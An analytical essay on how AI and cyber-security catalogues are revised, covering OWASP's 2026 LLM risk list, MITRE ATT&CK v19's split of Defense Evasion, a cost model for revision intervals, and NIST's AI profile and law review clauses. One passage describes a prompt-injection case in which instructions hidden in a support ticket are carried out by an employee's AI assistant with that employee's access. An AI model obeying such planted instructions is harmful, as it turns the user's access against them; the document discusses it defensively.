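Many of the people and companies involved with the list sell AI security. Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems...*). In September 2026 OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as new Gold sponsors of the wider project, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver sponsors. Trend Micro, the security vendor that published *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, also describes itself as a Gold sponsor.

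The rise of Excessive Agency suits companies that sell controls for agents, such as Zenity. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that the risk's third-place ranking "tells enterprises where to start".

None of this shows that sponsors influenced the vote, and two facts count against it. Excessive Agency also did well in the incident record, which a sponsor would find much harder to influence than a poll. And the measures Wilson recommends, according to Constantin, are mostly old ones: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Companies can do much of this with access controls they already have. A subtler bias is more likely, because people who spend their days selling or running defences against attackers will tend to rank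 attacks above accidents, as happened with misinformation. OWASP could test for commercial bias by recounting the vote without security vendors' employees to see whether the order changes.

Commercial interests are easier to see in what vendors write about the list afterwards. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the internet company Akamai, Meiri (2026) says that Excessive Agency and Hidden Context Exposure both gained prominence in the new edition. Hidden Context Exposure got a broader definition but fell from seventh to eighth. Meiri then announces a forthcoming Akamai feature that detects attackers probing for this kind of hidden information.

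### What a change of rank can show

Ranks are relative, so an entry can fall without its risk shrinking. Excessive Agency overtook Supply Chain as well as Data and Model Poisoning, pushing each down one place. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that Improper Output Handling similarly dropped "because everything above it got more urgent".

This accounts for only part of the fall. Five entries passed Improper Output Handling between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, while Hidden Context Exposure and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses each fell one place but still finished above it. Improper Output Handling therefore fell in the combined evidence even relative to entries that weren't rising. That could reflect better defences, fewer reports or less interest among voters. The lower rank doesn't justify removing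 checks on a model's output, particularly as OWASP widened the entry to cover more ways unchecked output can do harm.

A rise in rank doesn't mean that each system has become more dangerous either. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were simple chat interfaces, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents and 5% of them have a serious incident in a year, for a total of 50 incidents. Two years later, 10,000 companies use agents and only 1% have an incident, for a total of 100. The count has doubled, although the risk to each company has fallen by 80%. To distinguish wider use from higher risk, OWASP would need to know how many systems were in use, which an incident database doesn't record.

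The change of method makes the 2025 and 2026 editions even harder to compare. OWASP ranked the 2025 list by vote alone, so Misinformation might have risen in 2026 even if no practitioner had changed their mind. Comparing the 2025 ranks with the 2026 ranks based on votes alone would better show whether opinion has shifted.

An entry's rank and text can also change independently. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a subsidiary of the Japanese technology group NTT Data, notes that Excessive Agency rose in rank although OWASP added little to its text. The column interprets this as a danger that specialists had already described and that has now appeared in practice. Prompt Injection kept its rank, but OWASP added a lot of material about agents to its entry. In one new example, an attacker writes instructions in a support ticket, and an employee's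 AI assistant reads them and carries them out with the employee's access rights. A company that reviewed only the entries whose rank had changed would have missed this material.

The advice on prompt injection has changed even more than the text. Wilson recalled that when the list began, the attack seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old attack that slips commands into a website's database and that careful programmers can largely prevent. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. The 2026 edition tells readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This is probably the most consequential change in three years of the list, although prompt injection ranked first throughout.

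The rise of Excessive Agency is the easiest change to act on, since both the vote and the incidents support it and the main remedy, removing access that an agent doesn't need, takes little effort. But Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it leaves an organisation less secure. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Fast detection is useful, but it comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer's file to a stranger. He also objects to the remedy rather than to the risk's higher ranking. A company can use a ranking to decide which risk to look at first, but to choose a defence it needs evidence about defences, which neither a vote on risks nor a count of incidents provides.

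## What a revision costs the people who use the old version

A catalogue saves people from describing an attack every time they mention it. A security team can write "T1562" in a rule, a contract or a spreadsheet, and anyone can look up what it means. This works only while the code keeps its meaning. MITRE makes each change to ATT&CK once, but everyone who has copied an affected code has to find the copies and decide what to do with each. These changes affect many people. MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations.

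### How MITRE replaced "Impair Defenses"

Until April 2026, T1562 covered attackers who damage or switch off a victim's security measures, for example by stopping an antivirus program or changing firewall rules. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* page listed it under the tactic Defense Evasion. It had 12 sub-techniques. In version 19, MITRE retired all 13 entries and spread their content over 11 new identifiers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which compares versions 18.0 and 19.0 entry by entry, confirms the replacements:

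| Old identifier | What the entry covered | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| T1562, T1562.001, T1562.006 | Damaging defences in general, disabling security tools, blocking warning signals | T1685 |
| T1562.002, .008, .011, .012 | Windows logs, cloud logs, faked security alerts, Linux audit logs | T1685.001 to .004, in the same order |
| T1562.004, .007, .013 | Firewalls on computers, in the cloud and on network devices | T1686, T1686.001, T1686.002 |
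| T1562.009 | Restarting a computer in safe mode, where security tools may not run | T1688 |
| T1562.010 | Forcing a system back to an older, weaker version of a feature | T1689 |
| T1562.003 | Stopping the record of typed commands | T1690 |

MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth covers hiding from defences and takes over the old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment covers breaking defences and has a new one, TA0112. People who rely on the number TA0005 will misread it, because its name and meaning have changed. The technique "Disable or Modify Tools" kept its name but moved from T1562.001 to T1685, so people who search old documents for the new number will miss it.

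There was a good reason for the split. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide from a company that sells software for handling security alerts, explains that defenders need to search for further signs when an attack is hidden, but contain the attack immediately when a defence is broken. But the guide also points out that no adversary changed their behaviour when v19 came out on April 28.

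### From detection rules to yearly statistics

Suppose a company has written a detection rule that raises an alert when someone stops its antivirus program, and has labelled the rule T1562.001. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic's guide for customers of its security software, explains that the software automatically updates the labels on Elastic's own rules, but customers have to relabel theirs by hand. Until the company does so, its rule should still catch the same behaviour, because the label is only a description. However, Elastic leaves rules with retired labels off its coverage grid, so a manager could see a gap in the company's defences that doesn't exist.

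Relabelling this rule is easy because T1562.001 has a single replacement. A rule about firewalls is harder. The change log lists T1686 as the replacement for T1562.004, but version 19 also added T1686.003 for the firewall built into Windows, so somebody has to read the rule to see which one fits. Rules labelled T1211 also have to be read, because T1211 used to cover exploiting a software flaw to evade defences and now covers only exploiting one to hide, while exploiting one to break defences falls under the new T1687.

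An update can narrow what an entry in a risk register, the list of risks that an organisation tracks, covers. For example, an entry might read "T1562, Impair Defenses: high risk, owner: head of IT". MITRE gives T1685 as the replacement, but firewalls, safe mode, downgrade attacks and command records now belong to four other techniques. If the organisation only replaces T1562 with T1685, the head of IT may no longer be responsible for them on paper. T1685 does still mention damage to defences "more broadly", which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To keep the old scope, the register needs to list all five techniques.

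Training is easier to fix. D3 Security recommends briefing analysts on the difference between hiding from defenses and breaking them, which should not take long. It also warns about playbooks, the written or automated instructions for responding to an alert. A playbook that treats everything formerly under Defense Evasion alike would ignore the difference the split was meant to capture.

Procurement questionnaires go wrong when buyer and supplier use different versions. If a buyer asks in March whether a product detects T1562 and a supplier answers in May from version 19, the supplier can truthfully say that the catalogue no longer uses that technique. The buyer can't compare this answer with one from a competitor still on version 18. A single supplier can also use two versions at once. In *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, a 2026 post on Palo Alto Networks' customer forum, a user of the company's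 detection software complained that Palo Alto's threat reports cited version 19 while the software's menus still seemed to be on version 16. The user could file a Defense Impairment attack under the old "Evasion" heading, which was wrong, or leave the label blank.

Audit evidence often depends on a chain of references. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562 Impair Defenses* page links the technique to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. These controls include continuous monitoring (CA-07) and restrictions on who may change a system (CM-05). A company might show an auditor that its monitoring covers T1562. That evidence is still true after April 2026, but it refers to a retired entry, and the auditor can't judge it without knowing which version the company used. ATT&CK has no transition period like the three years for ISO/IEC 27001,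 so the company and its auditor have to agree on a version themselves.

Yearly statistics are the hardest to repair. Suppose a company recorded 1,000 alerts under Defense Evasion (TA0005) in one year, 700 for hiding from defenses and 300 for breaking them. If it faces the same attacks after relabelling its rules, it will record 700 alerts under TA0005 and 300 under TA0112, and a chart of TA0005 will show a 30% fall. In Elastic's software, each alert keeps the label it had when it was raised, so a search for TA0005 during the changeover returns some alerts that use the old meaning and some that use the new one.

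Elastic suggests searching for both tactics together. The result is close to the old total but leaves out a few techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics, such as Execution. MITRE also filed some techniques under both new tactics, so a company that adds separate totals for the two will count some alerts twice. Comparing techniques is safer. The company can add its old counts for T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 and compare the sum with its count for T1685. It can't divide a T1685 count among the three old entries, because the new label doesn't show which of them would have applied.

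### Identifiers and version numbers

The simplest protection is never to give an old identifier a new meaning. MITRE gave TA0005 a new meaning, which had the advantage that existing rules covering hiding techniques kept working. But two new identifiers would have been better for statistics, because a search that returns nothing after April is easier to notice than one that returns slightly different results.

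MITRE handles retired techniques better. Before 2020 the code for disabling security tools was T1089. MITRE replaced it with T1562.001 and then with T1685. Glexia, a security company that mirrors ATT&CK data, shows T1089 as revoked directly by T1685, so a reader with a seven-year-old document can find the current entry in one step.

Keeping retired entries also lets a publisher restore them. In October 2026 MITRE restored a mobile technique, "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022. Links between entries can change even when the entries' identifiers do not. For example, MITRE's *Detection of Defense Impairment through Disabled or Modified Tools across OS Platforms* (2025) has kept the code DET0497 since October 2025 but now points to a technique that MITRE created six months later.

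ATT&CK has a version number for the whole catalogue and another for each entry. When a new entry replaces an older one, its version number and creation date can mislead readers. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists T1685 as version 1.0, created on 14 April 2026, yet its examples include Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. An analyst who sorted techniques by creation date to find new threats would wrongly count switching off antivirus software among the newest.

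### ATT&CK's classes of change

MITRE sorts the changes in each release into eight classes. The definitions below are MITRE's, and the last column is a rough guide to the work each class creates.

| Class | Definition | Likely work for a user |
|---|---|---|
| New | Present only in the new release | Decide whether it matters |
| Major version change | For example, 1.0 to 2.0 | Check every use of the entry |
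| Minor version change | For example, 1.0 to 1.1 | Read the change |
| Other version change | Any other step, such as 1.0 to 1.2 | Read the change |
| Patch | A small fix, such as a typo, with the same version number | Usually none |
| Revocation | A different entry replaces this one | Move references to the replacement |
| Deprecation | No longer in use, with no replacement | Drop the reference or mark it as historical |
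| Deletion | No longer in the data | Look it up in an old edition |

The distinction between revocation and deprecation saves the most effort, since only a revoked entry has a replacement that old references can point to. The major version class is also useful because it can reveal changes that a team would miss by comparing only descriptions. An entry on ransomware that deliberately spares certain files went from version 1.0 to 2.0 when MITRE moved it from Defense Evasion to Stealth, although its description stayed the same.

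### Change logs and crosswalks

MITRE publishes one change log for people to read and another in JSON, which programs can process. MITRE lists the old and new values of every field that changed, so a program can do most of the searching. Bergeron and Robbins describe a free tool called the Mappings Editor. Users load their own table of controls and techniques and choose the version they want to move to. The editor flags each row whose technique has changed and shows any changes to the technique's identifier, name, description or mitigations. A person then decides what to do with the row and marks it as done.

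A program that ignores revocations can still misclassify techniques. In version 19, MITRE marked T1562 as revoked but also changed its tactic from Defense Evasion to Stealth, although the technique that replaced it belongs to Defense Impairment. Software that read only the tactic would classify disabling an antivirus program as Stealth.

For the April split, MITRE also supplied a crosswalk, as a spreadsheet and in JSON, showing what happened to each technique. It had given users about six months' notice. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reported the plan after a MITRE conference in October 2025, when MITRE still planned to call the second tactic "Impair Defenses". Anyone who relabelled their charts straight away had to change the name again in April, so early notice is most useful for planning staff time.

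OWASP's crosswalks link its guidance to other publishers' frameworks. One is an appendix to its 2026 list. Another, the GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, is a separate open resource announced in September that covers established security and compliance frameworks. Somebody with an old OWASP questionnaire needs a crosswalk between editions, because the entry numbers are ranks and can change when the list is revised. "LLM03" meant data poisoning in 2023, supply chain risks in 2025 and excessive agency in 2026. Respan's table of the three lists is enough to trace these changes for most purposes, but OWASP would be the natural publisher of an official one.

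### What the AI catalogues have and lack

| Tool | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Yes | Yes, since the 2025 edition |
| Fixed copies of old editions | Yes, one for each tagged version | Yes, though NIST replaced the 2025 file once after release |
| Label that shows the size of a change | Until the switch to dates, such as 2026.05 | No, only a year |
| Data that programs can read | Yes | No, the taxonomy is a report |
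| Record of changes | Release notes, and users can compare the tagged files | A summary in prose |
| Classes of change like ATT&CK's | No | No |

ATLAS has most of the parts. Its main weakness is that it lacks classes of change, but MITRE could easily apply ATT&CK's definitions to it.

NIST's taxonomy is the harder of the two to update from. Its identifiers have not yet been through a finished revision, so it is too early to tell what NIST will do with codes it no longer needs. A company that has put NISTAML.015 in its risk register will have to compare two long reports by hand when the 2026 edition is final. NIST could prevent most of this work by publishing a spreadsheet that lists the 23 attacks in the 2025 index, what happened to each and why. The editors have to make these decisions anyway, so writing them down should take only days.

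### How far behind users are

There is little data on how long people take to adopt a new edition, and even less on how often they choose the wrong replacement for an old entry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project page for ATT&CK Sync, its tool for comparing versions, mentions "widespread difficulties" in keeping up with ATT&CK but doesn't quantify them.

The best figures come from the same centre's own work. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, listed the centre's seven mapping projects, which link ATT&CK to things like the security features of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and gave the ATT&CK version that each one used. ATT&CK had just reached version 16. The newest mapping in each project was between two and eight versions behind, with a median of six, or about three years. The sample is small and comes from a research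 group that built most of the mappings as separate projects, so it can't be taken as typical of companies. But the group belongs to ATT&CK's publisher, so it is unlikely that the mappings were out of date because the group didn't know about the new versions.

The update to the mapping for Amazon's cloud was delayed by more than three years mainly because nobody had been assigned to do it, not because of the amount of work. The mapping was on version 9, and MITRE had since added 107 techniques and modified 480. Bergeron's team started the update on 1 November 2024 and finished in under six weeks. The centre then committed to releasing an updated mapping every six weeks, with funding from seven member organisations.

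Crosswalks, like Cisco's comparison of catalogues, can be out of date when they are published. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) matches attack techniques to a framework of tasks for securing the software supply chain. It came out in July and uses version 16.1, although version 17 had been released in April. It states the version, so readers can work out what has changed since. The Palo Alto customer's complaint suggests a longer delay, since version 16 was about 18 months old when version 19 came out. But the complaint is one person's account, based partly on what the menus looked like.

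### Does frequent revision wear people out?

Some of the work of adopting a new edition does nothing for security. D3 Security admits that relabelling makes reports more accurate and helps sort alerts more precisely, but doesn't by itself make a company safer, and that a faulty rule is still faulty under a new heading. A team that has to show an auditor up-to-date labels may well spend a week updating them and put off testing whether its rules work. More frequent revisions make these delays more frequent too.

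A common reply is that small, well-marked changes cost less than rare large ones. This is only true under certain conditions. Suppose each upgrade has a fixed cost F, for reading the notes, briefing staff and getting approval, and each changed entry costs c. With k upgrades and N changes in a year,

total cost = k × F + N × c.

If F is 10 hours, c is half an hour and 40 of a team's entries change each year, two upgrades cost 40 hours and twelve cost 140. Splitting the same changes into smaller batches makes them more expensive. But if a change log and an editor like MITRE's bring F down to one hour, twelve upgrades cost only 32 hours. The marking saves the money, and the small size of the changes helps mainly because a small batch is easier to check and to fit around other work. (The formula also leaves out entries that change twice. A team that skipped the versions between T1089 and T1685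 had to relabel once, and a team that kept up had to do it twice.)

Users don't have to adopt every release, though. ATT&CK Sync can compare any two of the versions it covers, so a company can stay on one version for two years and then handle all the changes at once. This weakens the objection to frequent publication, but only if suppliers let customers choose their version, and some don't. Elastic's customers can no longer give a new rule a label from version 18 or earlier, and the Palo Alto customer wanted version 19 but couldn't get it.

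A regular schedule doesn't guarantee small changes either. Version 18, in October 2025, replaced ATT&CK's advice on detection with a new structure and deprecated its data sources. ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, called this the most significant update to the catalogue's defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*. ATT&CK split Defense Evasion only six months later. Version 20 was much less disruptive and mostly added material.

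Adding a technique barely affects existing users, because no old document refers to it, so a publisher can add techniques as often as it has good ones. Renumbering, merging and splitting affect every document that uses the old codes. A publisher could save those changes for an occasional release, announced well ahead and supplied with a crosswalk from the old codes to the new ones. An AI catalogue could then add new attacks on agents every month while keeping the codes already in contracts and registers the same for years.

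## How often to revise, and what should trigger it

A publisher choosing a revision interval has to weigh the harm from techniques missing from the current edition against the cost of producing and adopting a new one. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the interval, the production lag and the costs interact, but it can't be used to choose an interval for a real catalogue.

### How many techniques are missing

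Suppose researchers discover λ new techniques a month at a steady rate, and a publisher issues an edition every T months with a production lag of L months. On the day of publication, the edition lacks the λL techniques that researchers discovered after the cut-off. Another λT accumulate before the next edition replaces it. The number missing rises steadily from λL to λ(L + T), so the average is

missing techniques = λ(L + T/2).

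With two new techniques a month (λ = 2), this gives:

| Interval T | Lag L | Missing on publication day | Missing just before the next edition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Switching from annual to monthly editions removes fewer than half of the gaps, because each edition still relies on evidence that is six months old. The publisher would also have about six editions in preparation at once. Cutting the lag between collecting evidence and publishing it to one month removes most of the remaining gaps.

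A six-month lag is realistic. MITRE took slightly longer on its 2025 list of software weaknesses, and some documents take much longer. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced a NIST guide from 2012. NIST released the draft on 3 April 2024 and the final text exactly a year later. Public comments can bring in new evidence during such a year, but a catalogue that closed its list at the draft stage would lack 24 techniques when published.

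### The cheapest interval

Let c be the cost of one revision, including the time users spend updating their rules and registers. Users' time is easy to leave out, but the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) record that security chiefs' hands are "already full" with current operations. Let h be the harm that one missing technique causes in a month, in the same units as c. The average cost per month is then

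C(T) = c/T + hλ(L + T/2).

A longer interval spreads the cost of each revision over more months but leaves more techniques missing. The total is lowest where these two effects balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

−c/T² + hλ/2 = 0, so T* = √(2c/(hλ)).

If c = 36, h = 1 and λ = 2, then T* = √(72/2) = 6 months. (Warehouse managers use a formula of the same form, the "economic order quantity", to decide how much stock to order at a time.)

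The lag L does not appear in T*, so publishers with the same costs should publish equally often whatever their lag, though a longer lag leaves readers worse off at every interval. With yearly editions and a six-month lag, the total cost is 27 a month. Publishing every six months, the ideal interval, lowers it to 24. Keeping yearly editions but cutting the lag to four months lowers it to 23, so a publisher with limited staff might do better to speed up production than to publish more often. Monthly editions with the six-month lag would cost 49, because the publisher and its users would bear the cost of a revision every month.

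Choosing a somewhat wrong interval raises the total only slightly. Publishing every three or twelve months instead of every six raises it from 24 to 27. This is reassuring because nobody is likely to know c or h to within a factor of two.

Because of the square root, the interval should also shrink more slowly than discoveries speed up. MITRE added about 0.7 techniques a month to ATLAS until September 2025, and about 4.4 a month over the following eight months. If these were rates of discovery (they also reflect how many people contributed), the best interval with c = 36 and h = 1 would have fallen from about ten months to about four. At the higher rate, monthly releases like those of ATLAS would be best only if c were about 2.2, one sixteenth of the example's value. A value that low is plausible for a database that mostly gains entries, but much less so for a standard that auditors enforce.

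### What the model leaves out

In the model, all missing techniques are equally harmful, but in practice one may let attackers empty a company's mailboxes while another may work only in a laboratory. The harm in the model also ends when a technique is added to the catalogue, although users may take years to adopt a new edition. A constant adoption delay would add to the lag, and the publisher can do little about it.

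Discoveries also come in bursts, for example when a new kind of product gives researchers something new to attack. If a burst is equally likely at any time, the long-run average stays the same. In the worst case, though, the burst comes the day after a cut-off, and with yearly editions and a six-month lag, the new techniques stay out of the catalogue for 18 months.

The formula's most serious omission is probably the errors that rushing causes. It counts all of the lag, L, as waste, but MITRE spent most of its six months on the 2025 list asking other organisations to check the recorded causes. Skipping this step would have shortened the lag but left more errors in the list, and users would have had to deal with the errors and then with the corrections. A publisher should cut waiting time first, such as months in which nobody works on a draft, and cut checking last.

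### What should start a revision

A fixed interval is only one way to decide when to revise.

| Trigger | A revision starts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The date arrives | Urgent news has to wait |
| Serious incident | An attack does more than a stated amount of harm | Some victims never notice or report an attack |
| Capability threshold | An AI model passes a stated test | The test may miss the change that matters |
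| Expiry date | The old text is about to lapse | Readers may have no valid text if the publisher is late |
| Calendar with out-of-cycle updates | The date arrives, or something urgent happens first | Somebody has to judge what is urgent |

A fixed schedule requires the publisher to check old advice that the other triggers can easily miss. But setting a date does little by itself to ensure that a revision happens on time. NIST planned to update its taxonomy of attacks annually, but the first update was late, and the old edition stayed in place unchanged.

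Revising after a serious incident concentrates effort on attacks that do real damage, but the update comes only after the damage is done. This trigger would also have given readers poor guidance on prompt injection, which OWASP's voters ranked first although it fell outside the top ten by incident count. A publisher that uses it should at least define a serious incident in advance, so that editors aren't arguing about the definition when readers most need the update.

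A capability threshold can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Britain's NCSC did something similar in December 2026, when it called for faster security fixes because AI models had succeeded on a hacking test. This trigger suits advice about attackers who use AI, but it is less suited to advice on protecting AI systems, because a company can make its assistant far more dangerous by connecting it to the payroll system without changing the model. A threshold also works only once, so after models pass the hardest test, somebody has to build a harder one before there can be another trigger.

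An expiry date puts the most pressure on a publisher, because the document visibly lapses if the publisher does nothing. The payment card industry safely used one to retire version 3.2.1 of its standard, because version 4.0 had already been available for two years. Expiry without a replacement is much riskier. If NIST's 2025 taxonomy had expired after a year, readers would have had no valid edition from March 2026 onwards, although most of its content was still sound. Expiry seems better suited to details that age fast, such as a recommended set of test attacks. For the rest, a label with the date of the last review would warn readers without withdrawing the text.

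A calendar with out-of-cycle updates looks like the best choice for most AI catalogues. In the model, yearly editions with a six-month lag result in 24 units of harm a month. Suppose that one technique in ten is severe, and that severe techniques cause half of the harm. If the publisher issues a short notice about each severe technique within a month of discovery and leaves the others for the yearly edition, the harm from severe techniques falls from 12 units to 1, and the total falls to 13. Monthly editions with a six-month lag also reduce the total to 13, but they require eleven extra editions a year instead of two or three notices.

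This result depends on editors recognising severe techniques early. If they catch only half of them early, the total is 18.5, which is still a clear improvement. The arrangement can also fail if urgent notices take staff away from writing the main edition, so the publisher needs a strict limit on what counts as urgent.

### Layered documents

In a layered design, the publisher puts principles, such as "install security fixes promptly", in a main text that changes slowly. Technical details, such as the number of days allowed for a fix, go in annexes that change often.

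Another invented example shows how much separating the techniques from the principles could save. Suppose the techniques need two additions a month, each missing addition does one unit of harm a month, and each revision of their annex costs 9 units. The formula gives an interval of three months. The principles need a change only once every 20 months on average, but each missing change does four units of harm a month, and a revision costs 360 units because many organisations have to approve it and retrain their staff. Their best interval is 60 months. If both are in one document and every revision costs the full 369 units, the best interval is about 18 months, which is too long for the techniques and too short for the principles. Leaving aside the production lag, harm and revision costs together come to about 40 units a month for the combined document and 18 for the two separate ones.

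NIST has used this design outside AI. The core of its Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. For version 2.0, NIST decided to keep the core's examples and references to other documents online only, so that it could update them more often than the rest of the core (NIST, 2023). It took a similar approach to its 2025 guide on responding to incidents. NIST explains on its page *Incident Response* that the details "change so often and vary so much" that they no longer fit in one static publication. It moved the guide's links to a website where it can change them as needed (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations*).

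### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

NIST plans to apply the same design to AI security through two sets of documents under the Cybersecurity Framework. The Cyber AI Profile ranks the framework's outcomes by priority in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The control overlays are more detailed, and each one selects and adapts security controls from SP 800-53 for one kind of use. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

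The advice becomes more specific from one layer to the next:

| Layer | Example of its advice on access | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | The organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile | Give AI systems unique identities so that staff can trace what they do | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlay for predictive AI | Identify the minimum access that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs | Outline |

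The first row could stay the same for many years, but the second may need to change as companies give AI more independence. For example, in May 2026, slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) suggested telling organisations to store agents' passwords and keys in approved vaults instead of in code or prompts.

The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends outcomes that aren't tied to a particular technology, and deliberately leaves "AI" undefined so that the text stays useful "long into the future". The open definition protected the Profile against changes in technology, but a political decision still changed its title within a year. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and the project became the Cyber SI Profile.

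Agents were harder to address. Commenters on the draft asked for more about them, and NIST presented three options in its slides: a separate section, additions throughout, or additions to selected outcomes. Additions throughout would help a reader who looks up one outcome and wants everything relevant to it. But a separate section would fit a layered design better, because NIST could revise it without changing the other tables. Under the other two options, one new finding about agents could require changes in dozens of places.

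The format of the Profile matters for the same reason. NIST published the preliminary draft as a PDF, although most of its content is in tables. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed releasing an Excel workbook with the final PDF, partly because NIST can issue numbered versions of a workbook and users can convert it for their own software. A workbook would also make it easy to change one cell and mark the change. However, NIST has not committed to updating the workbook between editions of the PDF. Without those updates, the workbook would be more convenient than the PDF but revised no more often.

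### The fast layer is behind schedule

Neither set of documents is finished. NIST took comments on the Profile's preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, received more than 1,400, and planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and didn't list that draft. NIST's roadmap also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

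The overlays are further behind, although they should be the fastest-changing layer. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) aimed to publish the first two drafts no later than June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 2 December 2026, that outline was still the newest technical text on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

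NIST did make one quick change in response to an outside event, renaming the overlays project on 20 October, three weeks after the executive order. The new name took little research, whereas each overlay needs a risk assessment, a choice of controls and public comments. NIST didn't alter the documents it had already issued, so people searching for the project's material now need both names.

The planned order is also awkward because the overlay for agents comes last, even though companies are already using them. NIST intends to cover predictive AI first, then generative AI, then controls for AI developers. Starting with the best-understood systems is still a sensible way to test the method, and it gives NIST time to study the more than 500 responses to CAISI's request for information on agent security.

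The delay may help by letting NIST match the agent overlay to the index of agent attacks in the draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy, once that draft is final. NIST builds each overlay by matching attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, and it plans to print the relevant attack identifiers beside the controls. It could safely finish the predictive overlay with the 2025 identifiers, since that part of the taxonomy has been fairly stable. A drawback of layering is that when one layer changes its identifiers, somebody has to update the layers that cite them.

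Splitting a document into layers allows faster revision, but the annexes will still be slow to update if they go through the same drafts, workshops and approvals as the main text. NIST already has a quicker procedure for the references that link its framework to other documents. According to NIST's *Informative References* (2024), it posts each reference for 30 days of public comment before making it final. NIST doesn't test whether mappings from outside organisations are correct, and listing one doesn't mean that NIST endorses it.

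That would be too little review for advice on which safeguards to install. But once the first overlays are final, NIST could use a 30-day comment period for small additions, such as a new attack identifier listed beside an existing control, and keep the full process for changes to the controls themselves.

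## Review deadlines in AI law and official frameworks

A publisher that sets its own revision date can also move it, as NIST has done with its overlays. Legislators can instead set the deadline themselves with a review clause, which requires a body to re-examine a law, list or standard by a certain date. Several of the main AI laws now have one. Few of these clauses would help anyone notice a new attack, because most cover either the law itself or a single company's internal rules.

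### What each clause covers

If researchers discovered a new way to hijack AI agents, legislators reviewing a law could change which companies have to comply. A company reviewing its own safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risks, could decide to test its agents for the attack. But other companies would need a shared threat list to learn what the attack is called and how to recognise it.

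| Instrument | Subject of the review | Reviewer | Interval | If there is a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | European Commission | Yearly | The Commission reports it and may act |
| EU code of practice | The code | The Commission's AI Office | At least every two years | The office may arrange an update |
| EU code of practice | Each signatory's framework | The company | Yearly, or sooner after certain events | The company updates its framework |
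| California SB 53 | Each large developer's framework | The developer | At least yearly | The developer updates it "as appropriate" |
| California SB 53 | Three legal definitions | Department of Technology | Yearly from 2027 | The department advises the Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Each large developer's framework | The developer | Yearly from 2027 | The developer decides whether to update it |
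| Illinois SB 315 | Each large developer | An independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor reports it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The framework | NIST, with public input | By 2028 | NIST decides whether to update it |

None of the eight reviews is devoted to a catalogue of attacks on AI. The review of the EU's code comes closest, because the code includes a short list of risks that every signatory must assess.

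### The EU's yearly assessment

The EU AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether either of two lists in the Act needs amending. One list, in Article 5, covers prohibited practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work. The other, in Annex III, covers high-risk uses in eight areas, such as screening job applications. Companies may sell AI systems for these high-risk uses only under certain conditions. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

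The Commission reviews other parts of the Act less often. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas. A report on the Act in general is due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and one on enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. The yearly assessment could end before then, because it continues only while the Commission has the power to amend the annex. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

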